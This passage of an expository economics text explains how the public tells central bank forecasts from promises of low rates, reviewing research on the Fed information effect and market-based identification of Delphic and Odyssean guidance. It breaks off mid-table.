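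Other models also find that central banks can reveal their intentions only in part. Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that cheap talk could convey some information about the Fed's goals, as Bonomi and Uppal (2024) recount in *Kites and Quails*. In their own model, the central bank worries about the stability of large financial institutions, which benefit from low rates and choose investments that make it harder for the central bank to raise rates. Its guidance then leaves out some of what it knows about its intentions. It can say more if it puts less weight on the institutions' stability, because its interests then conflict less with theirs when it speaks.

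Bassetto applied his result to the guidance that followed the financial crisis. Economists disagreed about whether long periods of low rates were helpful, so the public could not know whether central banks thought so. By announcing that rates would stay low for a long time, the banks could show that they did, and could then use their existing credibility to persuade people that they would follow through. In his account, all actual guidance is partly Delphic and partly Odyssean.

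This works only if a bank with other intentions would not say the same thing. In the slump example, a bank that plans to have no boom has a loss of 4 if people believe its promise of 2 percent, and 16 if it admits its plan. Unless it expects the deception to hurt it later, it will make the same promise as a bank that intends to keep it.

A bank can also have reasons to make a promise sound like a forecast. A commentary on VoxEU, an economic policy website, considered this possibility for the "mid-2013" statement. Members of Congress were becoming more combative towards the Fed, and its officials were wary of anything that might cast doubt on their commitment to stable prices. Giving an expected date may have seemed the least controversial way to move towards the policy that was optimal in the models. If so, the committee could not say openly that it was planning a boom, although the plan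 depended on people expecting one.

### What listeners learn from a date

So far we have assumed that the public knows how bad the slump will be and is unsure only whether the central bank will keep its word. In practice, people also look to the bank for clues about the economy, so a promise of low rates can discourage them if they take it as a sign of a weak economy.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a slump will last between 4 and 10 quarters, with each whole number equally likely, so people expect 7 on average. The central bank knows the true length and announces how many quarters its rate will stay at zero. The bank is either a forecaster, which follows its usual rule and announces the length of the slump, or a promiser, which adds two extra quarters of low rates to create the boom that Krugman recommended. People can't tell which type the bank is, and before the announcement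 they expected no extra quarters.

The bank announces "8". If it is a forecaster, the slump will last 8 quarters. If it is a promiser, the slump will last 6. The number gives no hint as to which is true, because each type would announce "8" for exactly one of the seven possible lengths. A listener who thought there was a probability p that the bank was a promiser therefore still thinks so after hearing it, and now expects a slump of

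8 × (1 − p) + 6 × p = 8 − 2p quarters.

This is longer than the 7 quarters the listener expected before whenever p is below 1/2. The announcement is then bad news about the slump, although the bank may have meant it as encouragement. On the other hand, the listener also expects 2p quarters of extra low rates. If we count a quarter of slump and a quarter of extra low rates as equally important, the results are as follows:

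| Probability of a promise (p) | Expected slump, in quarters | Change from 7 | Expected extra quarters of low rates | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | +1 | 0 | Harmful by 1 |
| 1/4 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 1/2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Helpful by 1 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 2 | Helpful by 3 |

The announcement does more harm than good if p is below 1/4. If p is between 1/4 and 1/2, people become gloomier about the slump, but the prospect of extra low rates outweighs this.

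The threshold is higher for later dates, so a bank that tries to be more encouraging by naming a later date needs more people to recognise the promise. If it announces "10", the listener expects a slump of 10 − 2p quarters, and the statement does harm unless p is at least 3/4. Very late dates do identify the type of bank in this example. A forecaster would never announce "12", because no slump lasts that long, so only a promiser facing a slump of 10 quarters could say it. Everyone would then recognise the promise, but they would also learn that the slump was the longest possible. The announcement would still do harm, because three more quarters of slump outweigh two extra quarters of low rates.

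The temptation to renege makes the announcement more likely to do harm. If people think a promiser will keep its word only half the time, they expect p extra quarters of low rates instead of 2p, and announcing "8" is harmful for any p below 1/3. If they are sure that a promiser will renege, the threshold rises to 1/2, because the only good news left is that the slump may be short.

Nobody knows whether a quarter of extra low rates matters as much as a quarter of slump, and it may matter more. The central bank can normally cut rates to support spending when people become pessimistic, but not at the lower bound. Woodford explains that expectations about the recovery therefore have unusually large effects on the slump, and that in his earlier work with Eggertsson even a modest promise made it much milder. If a quarter of extra low rates counts for twice as much as a quarter of slump, the threshold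 for "8" falls from 1/4 to 1/6. However, Campbell and colleagues noted in 2016 that standard models of this type can make promises implausibly powerful. The illustration shows that the same words can help or harm, but not which they did in 2011 or 2012. It also assumes the same p for all listeners, whereas a later section covers a model with two groups who believe different things.

Listeners take "8" as bad news only because they think the bank knows more than they do about the slump. If they already knew that the slump would last 6 quarters, they would recognise "8" as a promise of two more quarters of low rates. By Bassetto's argument, the bank might then not have needed to say it. If they knew about the slump but not about the bank's preferences, they would learn from "8" that this bank favours keeping rates low for longer, and they would not become gloomier. Guidance is hardest to interpret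 when people are unsure about both the economy and the bank's intentions, as they were after the financial crisis.

Woodford criticised the FOMC's dates on these grounds in a 2013 paper. Because the committee had worded the dates as forecasts and never announced a change in its policy rule, the public could always read a later date as a gloomier forecast combined with the usual rule. People who read it this way and believed it would expect lower incomes and probably lower inflation, and would spend less now. Woodford concluded that such guidance would be worse than saying nothing about future rates. He thought a central bank could avoid the problem only by explaining the reasons for its interest-rate path, in particular any policy commitments behind it.

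The effect is conditional, and Woodford did not show that spending fell. He accepted that market interest rates dropped immediately after the August 2011 and January 2012 statements. But the drop doesn't show whether people had learned about the economy or about the Fed's approach to policy, because they would expect lower rates in either case. He also thought that some observers might have taken the dates for a commitment because the announcements were so unusual.

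Some committee members encouraged people to treat the dates as forecasts. Sandra Pianalto, who had voted for the "late 2014" statement, said in a speech that May, "This date is not a commitment" (Pianalto 2012). She explained that the date reflected the committee's judgment of when the economy would warrant a rate rise, and that the guidance would change if the outlook changed substantially. Her remarks fit the forecaster in the illustration.

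The use of a date may also have led listeners to take the guidance as a forecast. Woodford told the Minneapolis Fed (2014) that fixing the interest rate years ahead would be "a pretty shocking thing to do, if it were an actual promise". Even the promise that he and Eggertsson had recommended let the date of lift-off depend on the economy. A promise stimulates spending mainly through the average rate that people expect across all possible situations, so the bank gains little by ignoring the differences between them. Listeners who assumed the committee was sensible therefore had some reason to think it hadn't promised a fixed date.

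### Why conduct during the slump cannot settle it

People who cannot tell from a bank's words whether it is forecasting or promising cannot tell from its actions during the slump either. Both kinds of bank would cut their rate further if they could, so both hold it at zero.

After the announcement of "8", the forecaster faces a slump of 8 quarters and the promiser one of 6. The interest rate would be zero for all 8 quarters in both cases, so an observer could tell them apart only by looking at the economy in the seventh quarter. The bank was forecasting if the economy was still weak, and keeping a promise if the economy had recovered but the rate was still zero. If the bank had promised but gave in to temptation, it would raise its rate in the seventh quarter. By then the slump, when the promise could have encouraged people to spend, would be over.

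Even this late test works only if the bank predicted the length of the slump correctly. Suppose a forecaster announces "8" but the economy unexpectedly recovers after 6 quarters. The forecaster follows its usual rule and raises its rate in the seventh, just as a promiser breaking its word would. Or suppose a promiser announces "8" expecting a slump of 6 quarters, but the slump lasts 9. The usual rule still calls for a rate of zero when the promised date passes, so keeping the promise never requires the bank to depart from the rule, and no one learns whether it would have. In practice, people may also disagree about when the slump ended and what the usual rule then required.

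John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, insisted in his 2016 *Discussion of Language after Liftoff* that the economic outlook determined the guidance in the "mid-2013" statement, and that the lower bound, rather than the date, constrained policymakers. As long as a central bank would cut its rate further if it could, it gives up nothing by leaving the rate at zero, so keeping it there is no evidence of a promise.

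This also makes it hard for a central bank to earn a reputation for keeping such promises. Bassetto acknowledges that periods at the lower bound had been rare, but argues that credibility can carry over from other areas, such as a bank's record of controlling inflation. That record may not help much here, because it shows that the bank can resist the temptation to overstimulate the economy, whereas keeping a promise of extra low rates means accepting a boom, and perhaps above-target inflation, that it would rather avoid. As Woodford notes, people who expect a central bank to stick strictly to its inflation target have less reason to believe it will allow the boom.

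## What forecasters did when the Federal Reserve surprised them

An announcement of low interest rates should make people gloomier about the economy if they take it as a forecast of weakness, and more hopeful if they take it as looser policy. Economists can check which happened among professional forecasters, whom the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators has surveyed at the start of every month since 1976. About 50 banks, large companies and forecasting firms report the unemployment, inflation and growth they expect in each quarter of the current year and the next, and the newsletter publishes the averages.

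### The regressions of 2012

In their 2012 paper, Campbell and colleagues compared monthly changes in these averages with the surprises in FOMC announcements. They rebuilt the target and path factors from the daily prices of five futures contracts, and scaled the path factor so that 1 basis point of it raises the rate expected four quarters ahead by 1 basis point. They then fitted this equation to monthly data:

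forecast revision = a + b × (target factor) + c × (path factor) + other influences

In a standard model, a rise in expected rates unrelated to the state of the economy discourages spending, so the coefficient c should be positive for unemployment and negative for inflation.

The effect on unemployment forecasts had the opposite sign. Between February 1994 and June 2007, a rise of 1 basis point in the path factor was associated with a fall in the unemployment forecast of 0.08 basis points for the current quarter, 0.16 for each of the next two quarters and 0.19 for the quarter after that. The current-quarter estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and one of the 0.16 estimates is borderline. Inflation forecasts mostly rose, but even less reliably.

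The effect was small. When an announcement raised the rate expected in a year's time by 25 basis points, forecasters lowered their unemployment forecast for three quarters ahead by about 0.05 of a percentage point. The two factors together accounted for no more than 4 percent of the variation in forecast revisions, which is unsurprising, since forecasters hear a month's news between surveys.

Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters believed the FOMC knew something about the economy that they did not. On this view, forecasters infer from a surprise tightening that the economy is stronger than they thought, and also that policy will restrain it. The coefficient combines the two effects, so a negative coefficient for unemployment means the good news outweighed the restraint. The same equation implies that a surprise fall in expected rates would make forecasters more pessimistic.

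These years came before the promises for which this matters most. Between 1994 and 2007, the policy rate never fell below 1 percent, and apart from the disputed phrase of August 2003, the committee said little that anyone has interpreted as a commitment to depart from its usual rule. If forecasters treated its guidance as a forecast, they were probably right to do so.

The four economists repeated the exercise for August 2007 to December 2011, but there were so few announcements that the estimates are of little use. For unemployment three quarters ahead, the coefficient on the path factor was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.73. The standard error measures how far chance might have thrown the estimate off, and economists usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they treat it as different from zero. Here the true figure could plausibly lie between −1.3 and 1.6. The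 sample also ends before the "late 2014" statement and leaves out 18 March 2009, when ten-year yields fell by 51 basis points although the path factor rose by 32.

Even the earlier result depends on the starting date. When Campbell and colleagues began in 1990 instead of 1994, the path factor mattered less, and surprise rises in the *current* rate went with clearly lower unemployment forecasts. The FOMC gave little guidance in those first four years, which may explain the path factor's smaller effect, but not why the effect of the current rate vanished afterwards.

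### Staff forecasts as a measure of private information

The 2012 paper offered private information as an explanation but didn't measure it. Before each scheduled meeting, the Fed's staff prepare forecasts in a document long known as the Greenbook, which the Fed publishes about five years later. In their 2016 follow-up, Campbell and colleagues used the difference between these forecasts and the Blue Chip averages to measure what the committee knew and the public didn't. For example, if the staff expected 5.0 percent unemployment in a year and the private forecasters expected 5.3 percent, the committee had good news to reveal. The figures below come from the June 2016 draft.

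Each meeting had 15 such gaps, covering inflation, growth and unemployment in the current quarter and the next four. The economists condensed them into six numbers, one for the near term and one for the longer term for each variable. The six numbers for the current meeting and the six for the previous one together accounted for 23 percent of the variance in the change in the four-quarter-ahead futures rate on announcement days (an R² of 0.23). Campbell and colleagues called the part of the change that these numbers accounted for the Delphic part of the surprise, and compared forecasters' revisions with that part and the remainder separately.

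The table gives the change in the unemployment forecast, in basis points, that went with a 1-basis-point rise in the futures rate.

| Forecast horizon | Whole change in the futures rate | Delphic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter | −0.21 | −0.88 | −0.01 |
| Two quarters ahead | −0.19 | −1.08 | 0.09 |
| Three quarters ahead | −0.17 | −1.28 | 0.16 |
| Four quarters ahead | −0.18 | −1.18 | 0.12 |

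All four Delphic coefficients are well clear of zero, and none of those on the remainder is. The first column is roughly an average of the other two, weighted by their shares of the variance. For three quarters ahead:

0.23 × (−1.28) + 0.77 × 0.16 ≈ −0.17

So the Delphic part, which made up less than a quarter of the variation in the surprises, produced all of the puzzling responses. Growth forecasts followed the same pattern, rising strongly with the Delphic part and hardly moving with the rest. In the abstract of the 2017 printed version, Campbell and colleagues attributed the puzzling responses "entirely" to Delphic guidance.

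Some details fit this interpretation less well. Most of the explanatory power came from the gaps at the *previous* meeting, and the current meeting's gaps alone added nothing statistically detectable. The economists suggested that committee members take time to digest what the staff tell them. The longer-term growth gap also had the expected sign for the current meeting, but the opposite sign for the previous one. Finally, any twelve variables will account for some of the variance by chance. The same twelve accounted for 13 percent of the variance in the current-rate surprise, even though the tests found no relationship there.

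Campbell and colleagues declined to call the remaining 77 percent or so Odyssean, although Delphic and Odyssean are the paper's only two categories of guidance. By their account, a change in the futures rate contains the effects of any promise and any forecast, the knock-on effects of a surprise in today's rate, and any other news that arrived at the same time. It can also include a change in the premium that traders demand for risk. The regression removes only an estimate of the forecast's effects.

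That estimate also misses some Delphic guidance. The staff forecasts reach only four quarters ahead, so if the FOMC reveals that it expects a weak economy in three years, the effect on rates is counted in the remainder. The same happens if committee members disagree with their staff, or if they reveal they now care more about unemployment than before. Campbell and colleagues suspected that the remainder contained information about the long run, because it moved interest rates far into the future.

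If promises made up most of the remainder, a surprise loosening in it should have led forecasters to expect lower unemployment. The estimates for two to four quarters ahead have the expected sign, but the largest is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.13. The remainder might contain successful promises along with long-run forecasts that cancel out their effect, or it might contain no promises at all. The economists concluded only that their results left open the possibility of Odyssean guidance, then used a model of the whole economy to look for it in the years after 2008.

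### The same news and a stronger response

Campbell and colleagues hinted at a different explanation in the 2012 paper. They found that forecasts moved in the same puzzling direction when the Fed departed from the policy rule they had estimated for 1996 to 2007. This time they suggested that the committee was moving quickly because recent economic news had caught it "behind the curve". If so, the news could have changed the forecasts directly, without forecasters learning anything about the economy from the Fed.

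Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, developed this idea and applied it to the announcement-day results too. They started from the familiar equation of a policy rule plus deviations. A surprise can arise because the Fed deviates from its rule, because it sees economic conditions differently from the public, or because the public has the rule wrong. They argued that earlier researchers had overlooked the last possibility by assuming that everyone knows the rule.

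In their simple model, the Fed moves its rate by *a* points for each point of the output gap *x*, while the public believes the figure is *â*. Then:

surprise = (a − â) × x + deviation

Suppose the Fed cuts rates by 0.75 percentage points when output falls one point below potential, but traders think it cuts by 0.5. Forecasters submit their Blue Chip answers on the 3rd of the month. On the 5th, a bad employment report shows that output has fallen by a point, and traders price in a cut of 0.5. On the 17th the Fed cuts by 0.75, a surprise of −0.25. In the next survey the forecasters are more pessimistic because of the employment report. A researcher who looks only at the two surveys and the surprise may conclude that the cut made forecasters more pessimistic, when it may have made them slightly more optimistic.

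The timing is realistic, since FOMC announcements came on about the 17th of the month on average. Bauer and Swanson also found that eight months contributed most to the best-known version of the puzzle, a 2018 finding by Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson that growth forecasts rise after a surprise tightening. The economy was plainly weakening in four of those months (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008) and strengthening in the other four, which include the surprise tightenings of June 2003 and January 2004. In all eight, forecasters had reasons in the public data to revise their forecasts.

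To test the idea more generally, Bauer and Swanson added economic news to the regressions. They included the surprises in the latest employment, growth and inflation figures, a broad index of economic activity, and changes in share prices, commodity prices and the slope of the yield curve over the previous 13 weeks. This news accounted for 64 percent of the variation in unemployment revisions, compared with 3 percent for the policy surprises. The news also predicted 15 percent of the variation in the path factor, although all or nearly all of the news was public before the announcement.

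The next table shows how the path factor's coefficients changed between January 1990 and June 2019. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the average forecast for the next three quarters that accompanied a one-point surprise rise in expected rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Forecast | Without economic news | With economic news |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.24 (0.15) | 0.17 (0.10) |
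| Growth | 0.14 (0.23) | −0.37 (0.19) |
| Inflation | 0.08 (0.13) | −0.21 (0.11) |

All three signs reverse to match the textbook predictions. The new estimates are still imprecise, and only the growth estimate is close to twice its standard error. The reversal was sharper when Bauer and Swanson used Nakamura and Steinsson's single measure of the surprise, which combines the target and path factors. The unemployment coefficient went from −0.39 to 0.33, and both were at least twice their standard errors.

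Bauer and Swanson also objected that the original results were fragile. Campbell and colleagues found an effect on unemployment forecasts but not a reliable one on inflation, while Nakamura and Steinsson found an effect on growth and none on unemployment. This seems a much weaker argument than the reversal Bauer and Swanson found after adding the news controls. Estimates this noisy will be statistically significant in some samples and not in others even if the underlying effect never changes, and Bauer and Swanson's own unemployment estimates without those controls were negative in nearly every sample.

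It also casts doubt on the staff-forecast method. The staff finish their forecasts after the Blue Chip survey closes, so in the example above they would have seen the bad employment report, but the private forecasters would not. Part of the supposed private information would then be public news a few days old. Campbell and colleagues noticed this in 2016, but thought it would make their method less likely to find an effect. That is reasonable for interest rates if traders had already priced in the report correctly. It is less convincing for the forecast revisions, because forecasters would include the report in their next survey answers whatever the FOMC said. However, stale news does not easily explain why the gaps from the previous meeting mattered most, unless forecasters are slow to update.

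### Asking the forecasters

In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson wrote to the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel and asked how they revise their forecasts after an FOMC announcement. Thirty-six replied. The table shows how they said they would change their growth forecasts if the announcement pointed to unexpectedly high interest rates.

| Source of the surprise | No change | Lower growth | Depends on other factors | Higher growth |
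|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy rate | 13 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| The FOMC statement | 16 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymakers' rate projections | 14 | 18 | 4 | 0 |

If a surprise tightening were usually good news about the economy, some forecasters should have chosen the last column. They said they would respond to unexpectedly low rates in the opposite way, so none of them would automatically treat low rates as bad news. The Fed also publishes policymakers' forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, and 24 of the 34 forecasters who answered a question about these said they did not revise their own forecasts in response. One wrote, "I trust my outlook more than the Fed's". Some of those who never revise said they had usually learned what to expect from officials' speeches. Others said they would treat a surprise as a mistake that the Fed would later have to undo.

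Bauer and Swanson acknowledged that professional forecasters might be too proud to admit that they learn from the Fed. Because Bauer and Swanson had promised confidentiality and weren't customers, the forecasters had no commercial motive to boast, but vanity could still have affected their answers. The survey also asked about general habits, at a time when the policy rate was above 2 percent and the economy was growing. The five or so forecasters who said that it depends may include some who would have been alarmed in August 2011. One of them said the question to ask was "Does the Fed know something?"

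Macroeconomic Advisers, a forecasting firm that has twice won the Blue Chip award for accuracy, sends its clients a daily estimate of growth in the current and next quarters. In records going back to 2002, it had never revised the estimate because of an FOMC announcement. That fits the survey, although guidance about interest rates two years away would have little effect on growth over such a short period anyway.

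The forecasters' low opinion of the Fed's forecasts also seems fair. Bauer and Swanson compared the Fed staff's forecasts with the Blue Chip averages from 1990 to 2013. For unemployment three quarters ahead, the typical error was 0.73 percentage points for both. The staff did better on inflation in the current quarter and slightly worse two or three quarters ahead. Bauer and Swanson argued that because the staff can read the Blue Chip forecasts, the staff's forecasts should have been more accurate if the staff had any useful private information.

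This is good evidence that the Fed had no large advantage, but a small one could have escaped notice. For unemployment in the current quarter, the best prediction put a weight of 0.41 on the staff forecast and 0.58 on the private one, so each seems to have contained information the other lacked. This may only reflect timing, because Bauer and Swanson paired each staff forecast with the nearest Blue Chip survey, and whichever came second had fresher data. The Fed's actual accuracy matters less than what listeners believe about it, because a gloomy statement would still have alarmed forecasters who wrongly thought the Fed was well informed.

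Bauer and Swanson also checked how share prices moved in the half-hour around the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result. If these announcements had revealed a stronger economy, shares should have fallen less than usual after a surprise tightening, or even risen. Instead, a one-point tightening lowered share prices by about 8 percent, compared with 7 percent for the other 110 announcements.

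### Newspapers, and days when the Fed says nothing

Much of this dispute arises because a month passes between Blue Chip surveys. Acosta (2021), in *The Perceived Causes of Monetary Policy Surprises*, tried to shorten the gap by using articles about FOMC meetings that the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post* published from the day before each meeting to the day after. To measure the articles' tone, Acosta used a computer to count how often words such as "growth" and "output" appeared in the same phrase as words for rising or falling. Acosta then took the tone of the articles written after the meeting, subtracted the tone predicted from the earlier articles, and treated the difference as a revision of growth expectations.

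The largest fall came in March 2004. Before the meeting, the *Wall Street Journal* reported strong growth and expected little change in the committee's wording. Afterwards it reported that the statement's slightly less upbeat tone had driven down long-term bond yields. The index also moves loosely with the Blue Chip growth forecasts.

Acosta then compared the newspaper index with changes in expected interest rates before and after August 2003, when the FOMC began to give explicit guidance about rates. Before that, its statements had mainly described the economy and the risks to it. From May 1999 to June 2003, growth and rate expectations tended to rise and fall together, as they should if announcements revealed the state of the economy. From August 2003 to the end of 2006, they were essentially uncorrelated. Acosta attributes the change to listeners learning mostly about the economy in the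 first period and more about policy itself in the second.

The short window makes an employment report from two weeks earlier a less likely explanation, so this is some of the better evidence that FOMC statements have changed people's view of the economy. But the index measures what journalists wrote, and a reporter who summarises a gloomy FOMC statement will use gloomy words even if no forecaster changes a forecast. Bauer and Swanson attribute the apparent information effect in the early 2000s to the Fed's strong response to the downturn of 2001 and the recovery of mid-2003. Acosta also estimates that information about the economy makes up about 80 percent of a widely used series of policy surprises, but the estimate assumes that each kind of news had the same effects before and after August 2003.

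Acosta raised a more specific objection to an earlier draft of Bauer and Swanson's paper. Their controls include the change in share prices over 13 weeks, the period over which share prices best predict the surprises. When Acosta instead used six weeks, about the time between meetings, and dropped an activity index that traders could not have seen at the time, the evidence that news predicts the surprises disappeared. In another regression, controlling for recent news and one month of share prices reduced the link between rate surprises and Blue Chip growth forecasts by about half. Bauer and Swanson report that their results hold without the activity index. The criticism of the 13-week period remains fair, since the choice of period seems to affect how much of the puzzle the news explains.

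*Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak* (Miranda-Agrippino and Williams, 2026) questions Bauer and Swanson's explanation for the pattern. It measures how expected rates changed in the half-hour around the release of consumer price and employment figures between 1997 and 2025. The Fed makes no announcement at these times, so traders have little chance to discover that they had misjudged its policy rule. Yet older public news predicted these rate changes much as it predicts the surprises around FOMC announcements. It did not predict rate changes at randomly chosen times on the same days.

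Miranda-Agrippino and Williams concluded that mistaken beliefs about the Fed's rule are at best part of the explanation. They think traders revise their view of the economy in response both to the data and to information implicit in the Fed's announcement. Their argument is stronger for the data than for the announcement. If traders are simply slow to take in public news, an FOMC announcement could make them reconsider and catch up without revealing any private information. Sastry (2022) found evidence for something similar. After bad economic news, markets overestimated both future interest rates and employment, apparently because they trusted public data less than the Fed did. Sastry found that the central bank's signals about the economy had much smaller effects.

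This challenge doesn't undermine Bauer and Swanson's main regression either. They pointed out that the news belongs in the equation whatever the reason for its correlation with the surprises, and that leaving it out would distort the estimates just as much if traders were slow to react as if they misunderstood the Fed.

Other researchers now allow for both explanations. Jarociński and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, divide each surprise into a change in policy, a difference between the Fed's and the market's view of the economy, and a correction of the market's beliefs about the Fed's rule. Ai and Hu (2025), who favour the information explanation, note that the effect of surprises on growth forecasts has changed sign over time. Acosta, Ajello and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication*,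 found that the chair's press conferences have become the most important source of policy news. Bauer and Swanson, like Campbell and colleagues, studied only the announcements, so their results may not apply to a chair's answers to questions.

### Is a promise of low rates bad news?

If Campbell and colleagues are right, forecasters before the crisis took an unexpectedly low path for interest rates as a sign of a weaker economy, and this outweighed the stimulus they expected from it. A committee that wanted to make an Odyssean promise in 2011 would then have been addressing people who had long treated such statements as forecasts. Their past behavior would give some support to Woodford's worry that the dated guidance could do harm.

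If Bauer and Swanson are right, this support largely disappears. On their account, the forecasters were gloomy because they had read the same bad news as the Fed, and the low rates themselves made them slightly more optimistic. Bauer and Swanson concluded that policymakers can worry less about their announcements backfiring. But their account also suggests another difficulty in telling a promise from a forecast. If the public does not know the Fed's usual rule, it cannot tell whether an unexpectedly long period of low rates is a departure from that rule or whether the rule responds more strongly to the economy than it had thought. People could welcome the low rates in either case and still not know whether the Fed had committed itself to anything.

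Acosta's results fall between the two. They suggest that people learned about the economy from FOMC statements, but mainly when the statements were about the economy. Once the committee began talking directly about interest rates, growth expectations stopped moving with rate expectations. This is mildly encouraging for a central bank that wants to make a promise, although in those years the committee was mostly preparing people for higher rates.

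The disagreement is about the direction of a very small effect. Suppose an announcement lowers the rate expected in a year's time by 20 basis points. The largest of the 2012 estimates implies that forecasters would raise their unemployment forecast by about 0.04 percentage points. Bauer and Swanson's estimate with the news included implies that they would lower it by about 0.03. Neither change would be visible in a published forecast rounded to one decimal place. The averages could hide larger changes if some forecasters became more pessimistic and others more optimistic. Households don't have teams of economists and might respond quite differently.

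Even clear evidence that forecasters became gloomier would not show that they had misunderstood anything. When a central bank correctly forecasts a slump and people believe it, they learn early what they would have discovered anyway. People misread the bank when it promises to keep rates low despite a recovery and they wrongly infer that it expects a slump. To detect such misreadings, researchers would need announcements that they knew to be promises, and there are almost none from before 2007.

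## Separating the two kinds in market prices

Traders respond to a central bank's announcement within minutes, so price changes can show how they interpreted it before much other news arrives. Gürkaynak, Swanson and Wright (2026) review the methods that rely on this in *High-Frequency Identification*. The central bank makes its decision before the half-hour around the announcement begins, so price changes in that half-hour can't have influenced the decision, and researchers can treat the announcement as the cause of those price changes.

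Expected interest rates fall whether traders hear a forecast of a weak economy or a promise of unusually easy policy, so telling the two apart requires other prices. Expected inflation and share prices should fall after a forecast of weakness, because traders expect lower inflation and profits, but rise after a promise, because they expect more spending.

### Expected inflation as a clue

Andrade and Ferroni (2021), in *Delphic and Odyssean monetary policy shocks*, applied this idea to the European Central Bank (ECB). They studied 169 scheduled meetings between January 2002 and January 2016. On meeting days, the ECB published its decision at 1:45 pm, and at 2:30 its president began a press conference that lasted about an hour. Andrade and Ferroni measured how swap rates for terms of up to two years changed between 1:35 and 3:50, and split the changes into a target factor and a path factor.

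When the path factor raised the one-year interest rate by 10 basis points, expected inflation over five years rose by about 2 basis points and share prices hardly moved, which was strange for a measure of monetary policy. Andrade and Ferroni suspected that the factor mixed two kinds of news with opposite effects.

To separate them, they used inflation-linked swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. The fixed rate roughly shows the inflation that traders expect. Data on these swaps begin only in 2004, so the separation covers 135 of the meetings. Andrade and Ferroni looked for three separate influences, which economists call shocks, and required them to have these effects:

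| | Target shock | Delphic shock | Odyssean shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month interest rate | Moves | No effect | No effect |
| One-year interest rate | Unrestricted | Rises | Rises |
| Five-year expected inflation | Unrestricted | Rises | Falls |

For a surprise fall in expected rates, all the signs reverse. The Delphic shock then lowers expected inflation and the Odyssean shock raises it.

The signs alone don't determine how much of a rate change is Delphic and how much is Odyssean. Suppose an announcement lowers the one-year rate by 6 basis points and leaves expected inflation unchanged. If a basis point of either kind moves expected inflation by the same amount, the fall must be 3 basis points Delphic and 3 Odyssean. But if a basis point of Delphic news moves expected inflation twice as much as one of Odyssean news, the split is 2 Delphic and 4 Odyssean. Both splits fit the signs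 in the table, so researchers who use sign restrictions need another way to choose the sizes.

The path factor had a correlation of 0.70 with Andrade and Ferroni's Delphic shock and 0.46 with their Odyssean shock. Squaring these figures suggests that Delphic news accounted for about half of the path factor's variation and Odyssean news for about a fifth. On average, then, traders in these years took the ECB's guidance more as a forecast than as a change in policy.

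The next table shows what happened after a shock that lowered the one-year rate by 10 basis points during the announcement. The share-price figures cover the announcement window, and the others cover two days.

| | Delphic shock | Odyssean shock |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year riskless interest rate | −14 basis points | −5 basis points |
| Five-year expected inflation | −9 basis points | +8 basis points |
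| Yields on non-financial companies' bonds | −8 basis points | −8 basis points |
| Share prices | −0.2 percent | +1.4 percent |

The inflation figures are weak evidence for the labels, because Andrade and Ferroni imposed the signs of the inflation responses and extracted the shocks partly from inflation swaps. They did not use share prices or company bonds to build the shocks, so these offer a fairer check. Share prices rose clearly after an Odyssean fall in rates. Their drop after a Delphic fall was too small to distinguish from zero within the window, but clearer over a longer one.

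Company bonds give similar evidence. The credit spread, the gap between a company's borrowing rate and a riskless rate, widens when lenders worry more about default. Spreads widened after a Delphic fall in rates because company yields fell by less than riskless rates. They narrowed after an Odyssean fall, when company yields fell by more, but the narrowing was small compared with its margin of error.

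Andrade and Ferroni also estimated that an Odyssean shock that raised rates a year ahead by 25 basis points lowered industrial production by about 1.5 percent over two years, and core inflation by about 0.15 percentage points. These effects are about as large as those of an ordinary surprise in the current rate, and much smaller than standard models predict for a promise that people believe.

In July 2013 Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, gave forward guidance for the first time, saying that the ECB expected its rates to stay at or below their current levels "for an extended period of time". Andrade and Ferroni estimate an Odyssean shock of −4.8 basis points, one of the largest they find, though it would not stand out in the path factor alone.

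In December 2015 the ECB cut its rate on banks' deposits from −0.2 to −0.3 percent and extended its bond purchases by at least six months. The estimated Odyssean shock was +10 basis points, as if policy had tightened. Traders had expected more, as they had before the FOMC's cut of June 2003, and a reporter at the press conference asked Draghi why the ECB hadn't gone further.

### Share prices and good supply news

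In *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* (2020), Jarociński and Karadi used US share prices in place of expected inflation. They reasoned that a surprise tightening raises interest rates and lowers share prices, whereas news from the central bank that the economy is stronger raises both. Their categories are broader than Delphic and Odyssean guidance because they don't separate surprises about the current rate from surprises about future rates.

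Andrade and Ferroni object that Jarociński and Karadi's method would misclassify some forecasts. If a central bank reveals that it expects faster productivity growth, share prices rise because companies will earn more. Goods will also become cheaper to produce, so inflation should fall, and a bank following its usual rule will lower its rate. Jarociński and Karadi's method would count the lower expected rates and higher share prices as easier policy, although the bank had only made a forecast. Andrade and Ferroni would correctly call the news Delphic, because expected inflation would have fallen along with interest rates.

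The objection is sound in principle, but its importance depends on how often central banks surprise traders with news about supply. The dated guidance of 2011 and 2012 concerned idle resources and weak demand, and the two methods should usually agree on news of that kind.

### What rare, large reactions reveal

*Estimating the Fed's Unconventional Policy Shocks* (Jarociński, 2022) separates the shocks without assuming in advance which way each one moves prices. For each of 241 FOMC announcements from July 1991 to June 2019, it uses the half-hour changes in the near-term federal funds future, the two-year and ten-year Treasury yields, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares.

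Most of these changes are tiny, but a few are six or even eight standard deviations from the average, which would practically never happen if the changes followed a bell curve. Such data have fat tails. If independent shocks have fat tails, a very large reaction probably comes from one big shock while the others are small, so it shows what that shock does on its own.

Jarociński explains this with an example about supply and demand. Suppose that we observe only the changes in a good's price and quantity, and have two theories about what causes them:

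| | Effect on quantity | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1: supply shock of 1 | +0.94 | −0.14 |
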